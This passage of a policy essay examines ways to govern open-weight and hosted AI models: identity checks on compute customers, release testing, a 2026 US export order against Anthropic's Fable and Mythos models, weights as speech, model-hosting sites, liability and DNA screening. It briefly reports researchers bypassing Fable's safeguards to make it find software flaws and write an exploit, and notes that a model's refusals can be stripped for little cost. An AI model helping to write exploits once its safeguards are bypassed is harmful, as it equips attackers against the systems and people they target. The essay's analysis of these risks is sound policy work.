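Identity checks in banking are expensive. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial companies spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on fighting financial crime in 2022. The American figure is about $120 per person, more than the hobbyist's whole computing bill. It is also about 180 times the $229 million that FinCEN, the agency that enforces the rules, received in the 2024 federal budget, so nearly all of the cost falls on the companies and their customers.

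These figures cover much more than checking names, and a compute scheme would cost much less. Egan and Heim's version should be cheap because it would apply to a few very large customers of a few rich companies. The 2024 proposal would require checking every foreign account, which is closer to what banks do. A large provider could spread the cost over millions of customers, but a small one might stop serving foreigners.

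Banking also shows that a duty to report achieves little without enforcement. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, both reports and customers' attempts to avoid them rose sharply.

Filing more reports does not necessarily catch more criminals. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 100 of whom are doing something dangerous, and its warning system flags 90% of those 100 but also 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 dangerous customers and 9,999 innocent ones, so more than 99% of its warnings would be false. These figures are invented, and real systems may do better or worse, but any system that looks for rare offenders among many ordinary customers has the same problem. The problem would be especially hard to solve for compute, because the provider cannot look at the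 data to check whether a warning is false.

Some of Egan and Heim's suggested warning signs would also disproportionately affect particular groups. These signs include internet addresses in a "country of concern", large data transfers to or from it, and senior managers with current links to its research institutions. A legitimate start-up run by a Chinese academic could match all three. The 2024 proposal does require providers to have procedures for people whose identity they could not verify, including ways to correct mistakes, but a student who loses access for a month may still miss a deadline.

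Companies that fear penalties may turn away lawful customers too. Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia had told customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. A cautious data centre operator might refuse all Chinese companies, including those far below the threshold of 750 H100s. Banks have often done the same with customers they considered risky. *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (International Business Times, 2026) described companies trying to rent chips before Washington closed off access.

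Banks' identity checks are also supported by international cooperation that compute providers lack. An intergovernmental body, the Financial Action Task Force, sets common standards and publishes a list of countries that fail to apply them, and 166 national financial intelligence units share information through the Egmont Group. Without similar cooperation on compute, a customer who fails an American provider's check can try a provider in a country with weaker rules. Egan and Heim think the United States could use its control over chip supplies to persuade other countries to join a know-your-customer scheme.

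### Where identity checks would work better

Identity checks are more useful when the provider can also see what the customer is doing. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service receives the training data and knows which model the customer is altering. It can screen the data for obvious signs of abuse, test the altered model before releasing it, and refuse the job. It should test the model even when the data looks harmless, because harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards. If the company finds that a banned customer has returned under a new name, it also has evidence of what that customer was trying to do.

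The 2024 proposal would probably not cover many of these services. It defines a compute provider as a company that lets customers run software of their choice. A company whose customers only upload examples to its ready-made training program does not fit that definition. The proposal would therefore apply to companies that can see only how many chip-hours a customer uses, but probably not to companies that can read the customer's training data.

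For restricted closed models, identity checks can keep some people out and give trustworthy people more access, which might have helped Hugging Face's investigators. Since 2025, OpenAI has asked organisations to verify themselves with government identification before using some of its advanced models, and it has limited how often one document can verify a new organisation. These checks make it harder to open many accounts, but they help little when criminals buy access from a verified customer, so OpenAI still has to watch how people use each account.

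A hobbyist turned away by a fine-tuning service can still download a small model and modify it on a rented chip. The largest open models need far more hardware, so a small group that wants to modify one will usually find it easier to use a hosted service, which can check both the customer and the training data.

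## Can rules act on release, hosting, modification and use?

Before a harmful open model is used, a company has usually published the weights, a website has stored copies, and someone has removed the refusals or added an adapter. Chip registers and identity checks mostly miss the people who modify and use the model, because both activities need so little computing, but governments can also regulate each step directly. Release involves the fewest people, since most small actors start from a handful of companies' models.

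### Testing and delaying a release

Before publishing a model, a developer can test it, including by fine-tuning it for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. EU law requires risk assessment for the largest models. In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on new models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). By mid-October the administration had not published its framework, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that nobody outside the administration could tell which models it covered.

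A test prevents harm only if someone acts on a bad result. OpenAI and Moonshot published the weights of gpt-oss and Kimi K3 after the models were tested. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a mandatory review would need a ban on models that fail it. The article also quotes the reporter Tony Peng making the usual objection that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding companies. This is a good argument against banning a model that is already public, but a weak one against a rule that applies while only the developer has the weights.

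Developers can also release a model in stages. OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 and the full version that November, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But two recent Brown University graduates had published their own copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Sharing weights only with selected people is also risky. In 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone leaked it within about a week.

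Staged release works better for hosted models, because the testers never receive the weights. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations approved by the White House, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could host the model for a few months first and watch how people misuse it. This would reveal common kinds of misuse, but not what a skilled person could do by retraining the model.

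### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including its own foreign employees in America. The company switched both models off for everyone and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

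The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find software flaws. In one case it also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that all of them could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model. Anthropic had an interest in that finding. If the finding is right, the government withdrew a hosted model while a free one with the same ability remained available.

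Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. No company could make a similar fix to copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

The order was a new use of export law, because the Commerce Department had previously taken the view that remote use of software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the department had the power to make this change, since a customer who sends a question receives an answer and never sees the weights. The department could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But export law does not count it as an export when a foreigner in America receives a program in the form that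 computers run, even though an expert could work backwards from it to the source code.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

The case shows that a government can remove a hosted model worldwide within hours, but it provides no evidence that doing so prevented an attack. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the 18-day shutdown helped Chinese developers of cheaper open models. The institute campaigns for light regulation and gives no figures for the effect, but customers who lost a model overnight would have good reason to want their own copy of the next one.

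### Export controls on weights

The law is clearer for weights than for hosted access. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that giving someone a model's weights probably counts as releasing technology. But American export rules exempt software that is already widely available. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that President Biden's January 2025 rule on weights similarly covered some closed models but exempted published ones. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

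Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. Controls on weights could apply before publication, for example when a company sends them to a foreign partner or installs them in an overseas data centre. Controls could also apply to chips, which a foreign developer needs in large numbers to train the next model. Neither control affects someone who fine-tunes a model that is already public.

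A government could try to keep published weights from foreigners by making developers check every downloader's identity. A piece in Just Security argues that these checks would end open access without doing much about misuse at home. They would not work well abroad either, since one approved person could pass the file to everyone else. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends dropping export controls that fail and focusing instead on the companies that provide access to models, which are often better placed to act. This approach would cover hosted copies of open models, including those that some Artex users seem to have paid for, but not a copy on a criminal's own machine.

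### Are weights speech?

An American law that required permission to publish weights would also face a constitutional challenge. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department refused him a licence. According to an article in Lawfare, a district court held that both his academic paper and his source code were speech. It therefore ruled that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a restriction imposed before publication. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules.

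People can read source code, but nobody can read an argument or idea in the 8 billion numbers that make up a model's weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law may restrict weights because of what they do, since courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code. Another Lawfare article replies that language models have a claim to be speech because they are built from human expression and imitate it, though it accepts that this is contestable. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which would require the government to show that its rule served a compelling purpose and restricted as little speech as possible.

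The argument for regulating weights by what they do seems stronger, because people download a model to run it, not to read it. But it would not cover a research paper that explains how to train the model. A law could delay the release of the weights while the method stayed public, and for a small specialised model, the method may be all another group needs to train its own.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) proposes building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court required such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court promptly if it wanted to ban a film, and prove there that the ban was justified. Courts also expect clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse permission for reasons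 of their own.

A similar law for AI models might list the dangerous capabilities and the tests for them, and give an agency 30 days to decide. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could publish. The order against Fable would have failed such a standard, since it took effect immediately and Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The deadline would burden the agency, though, because properly testing an open model includes fine-tuning it for harm. Small developers would benefit most from clear standards, because they can't sustain months of negotiation with officials.

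### Developers in other countries

A release rule binds only developers that a government can punish. The EU can fine a foreign company that does business in Europe, but it has little power over one with no staff, assets or customers there. Someone in Paris can still download that company's model from a server in Asia.

This matters more now that the strongest open models are Chinese. A US ban on open releases by American companies would have denied attackers Amazon's Ergo but not the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

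In July, the Trump administration considered restricting open-weight models. Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea, and OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign.

China's government supports open release but increasingly wants to control it. In July President Xi Jinping said China must "encourage open source and openness" (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*). The same month, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) reported that officials had been discussing limits on foreign access with the country's leading technology companies. But the heads of Chinese laboratories told visitors that summer that nobody had pressed them to close their models, according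 to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expected China to combine these aims by sorting models into tiers. Companies could release basic models freely, the government would review advanced ones for security, and the most sensitive would stay in China.

A draft published on 16 October partly fits that prediction. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that it would add 40 technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports, banning 14 and restricting 26. The list includes 23 AI technologies, and companies would have to register before exporting them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of large models trained on what China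 classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data".

An account linked to state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and could release models openly and license them abroad. It also said the draft would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, app or API, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The American order of June took nearly the opposite approach.

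| Measure | Use of a hosted model | Private transfer of weights | Publication of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025 (abandoned) | Not covered | Licence for some closed models | Exempt |
| US order of June 2026 (lifted) | Licence for any foreign national | Licence | Not at issue, because Anthropic kept the weights private |
| China's draft of October 2026 | Not covered | Registration, with some bans | Registration, judging by DeepSeek and MiniMax |

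The Chinese draft could matter a lot to small actors, because it covers the models they most often modify. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that it would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws. At the time, GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open models for cyberattacks, was free to download. Any good programming model can write malicious code, so the ministries will have to decide whether the ban covers general models or only specialised tools. The draft was open for public comment until 15 November, and it had not stopped major releases by 4 November, when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

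### Model-sharing sites

After release, the sites that host models can make harmful ones harder to find. Hugging Face and Civitai ban sexual material involving children and sexual images of adults who have not consented. They rely heavily on automated checks and user reports because nobody could inspect every upload by hand. Hawkins and colleagues still found tens of thousands of downloadable models for making deepfakes, many apparently meant for sexual images.

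For years Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people but allowed models that could depict those people. In May 2025 it banned the models too, under pressure from its card payment processors. That July the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the removed models on Hugging Face. Users had worked together to save and re-upload them, often under names that hid whom they depicted.

The ban probably did some good. The 5,000 copies are about a seventh of the nearly 35,000 deepfake models that the Oxford researchers had counted on one site, although the two figures come from different searches and exclude copies on private computers. A model with a meaningless name is also harder for a casual user to find. But nobody has measured whether people made fewer abusive images afterwards.

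Removing a popular general-purpose model achieves even less. The start-up Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, and other users soon re-uploaded copies there. The withdrawal of the hacking program Artex failed in the same way. Removal works best for new adapters that few people have downloaded.

Payment companies acted on Civitai faster than any legislature did, but they aren't accountable to voters and can cut off lawful material just as easily. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host can lose its protection from liability if it knows it is storing something illegal and does not remove it promptly, but this helps only where the model itself is illegal. China Policy's *Institutionalising open source* reports that China goes further, allowing regulators to penalise hosts for failing to verify users' identities or to remove problematic models quickly.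 Identity checks on uploaders would help police trace someone who shares an abusive adapter, but they would also expose researchers and hobbyists who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

### People who modify models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, by Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2025), considers three ways governments could deal with people who make a model more dangerous by changing it. They could impose duties on those people directly. They could instead make the original developer reduce the risk from later changes, for example by limiting which changes customers can make. Or they could rely on other tools, such as voluntary guidance and clearer rules on who pays for harm.

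Williams and colleagues expect that governments will need rules for original developers, because modifiers are numerous, varied and hard to supervise. They think governments may also be justified in placing duties directly on modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. The EU already treats someone who modifies a model using more than a third of its original training compute as its provider, but removing a model's refusals takes far less compute.

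Making the original developer responsible works well for hosted fine-tuning, where the developer keeps control of the altered model. With open weights, the developer has to act before release, by filtering the training data, testing the model for misuse or withholding the weights. A law could hold the developer to those precautions, but not to controlling every later copy.

A duty on people who modify models could be much narrower than a requirement to assess every fine-tune. It might apply only to people who deliberately remove a model's safeguards and then publish it, or who advertise a model for crime. Someone who fine-tunes a model to speak Romansh would then have no duty. The law would need an exception for safety researchers, who remove a model's refusals to test what it can do. It would be almost impossible to find a person who never publishes the altered model.

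Suppose a company releases a model that refuses to help with fraud, a hobbyist removes the refusals and uploads the result, and a thief uses it to defraud a pensioner. The pensioner could blame the company for releasing a model whose safeguards can be removed for $100. The company would blame the hobbyist for removing them, and the hobbyist would blame the thief for committing the fraud. Under ordinary negligence law, a court would ask whether each of them took reasonable care and could have foreseen the harm. The thief's deliberate crime can relieve the company and the hobbyist of liability, but not always if it was easy to foresee.

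Proving the case would be just as difficult. The pensioner would have to show which model the thief used, and fine-tuning or merging can erase the watermarks that might identify it. If similar models were available, the company could also argue that the thief would have succeeded without its model. Even a pensioner who won against the hobbyist might recover nothing, because the hobbyist may have no money.

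The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles part of this. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets people claim for harms such as injury or property damage caused by a defect, without proving carelessness. A victim whose only loss was money would probably need another law. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, takes on the maker's liability. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any business, so it could cover a start-up that sells a modified model but not the hobbyist in the example. No evidence yet shows whether the directive will change how developers behave.

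Licences give the original developer another way to act against misuse. Meta's licence for Llama bans various harmful uses, so Meta could sue a modifier who broke its terms. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions. Even a strict licence does little against an anonymous person, and the victim of a crime usually cannot enforce it.

### Criminal laws on particular tools

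Fraud, hacking and making sexual images of children are crimes whatever tool the offender uses. In October 2024 a British court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for offences that included using AI software to make such images from photographs of real children. The police did not need a law on AI models to prosecute him, but they could act only after he had made the images.

A newer British offence covers the tool itself. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence would cover an adapter trained on photographs of abuse, but not an ordinary image generator that someone could misuse.

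This rule is better targeted than a compute threshold because it applies to an adapter that took 15 minutes to train and leaves harmless hobbyists alone. It also gives hosting sites a clear reason to remove such adapters. Police will still struggle to find one on a home computer unless they are already investigating its owner, and the offence is too new for conviction figures to show whether it deters people.

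The government later added a way for approved organisations to test whether image models can produce abuse material. Without this permission, a tester could have broken the law by getting a model to produce an illegal image.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of adults without their consent, including deepfakes. Since May 2026, websites have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act helps victims regardless of which model made the image, but it does not ban the model or stop someone from keeping the image privately.

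Action against commercial operators has had clearer results. San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of 16 popular "nudification" websites in August 2024. By June 2025, ten had gone offline or blocked users in California. These services need customers, payments and a public address, which makes them much easier to find than someone running an adapter at home. New sites can replace them, though, and the number of sites shut down or blocked does not measure how much abuse the lawsuit prevented.

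### DNA orders and software updates

Other controls make it harder for an offender who already has a model to turn its advice into harm. Someone planning a biological attack may need to order synthetic DNA. Many suppliers compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. President Trump ordered a revision of that policy in May 2025.

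Existing screening has serious gaps. In an FBI-approved test, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt (2024) sent disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Having the pieces is far from having a working virus, but an attacker can evidently split or disguise an order, much as a developer can split a training run.

AI protein-design models make screening harder because they can change a toxin's genetic sequence while perhaps keeping its effect. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that such redesigned sequences often got past screening software. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the sequences most likely to work. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 variants would have a 95% chance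 of succeeding at least once. But that person would also trigger about 97 warnings, which should attract attention if suppliers share them.

A legal requirement for every supplier to screen DNA orders would remove the easiest way to avoid the checks. Machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory would need similar controls, since their owners do not have to order from a supplier.

In cybersecurity, the equivalent measure is to fix known flaws sooner. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists flaws that attackers are already using and sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. In 2023 it reported that agencies fixed listed flaws nine days sooner on average than other flaws, and 36 days sooner on systems connected directly to the internet. Mandatory deadlines therefore seem to speed up repairs, although the figures do not measure how many attacks this prevented.

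A deadline of two or three weeks is slow compared with Artex's fastest attacks, which took only hours. But most of the autumn's attacks relied on weaknesses that ordinary good practice would have removed, so even a slow deadline could prevent many such attacks if small companies and hospitals had the staff to meet it.
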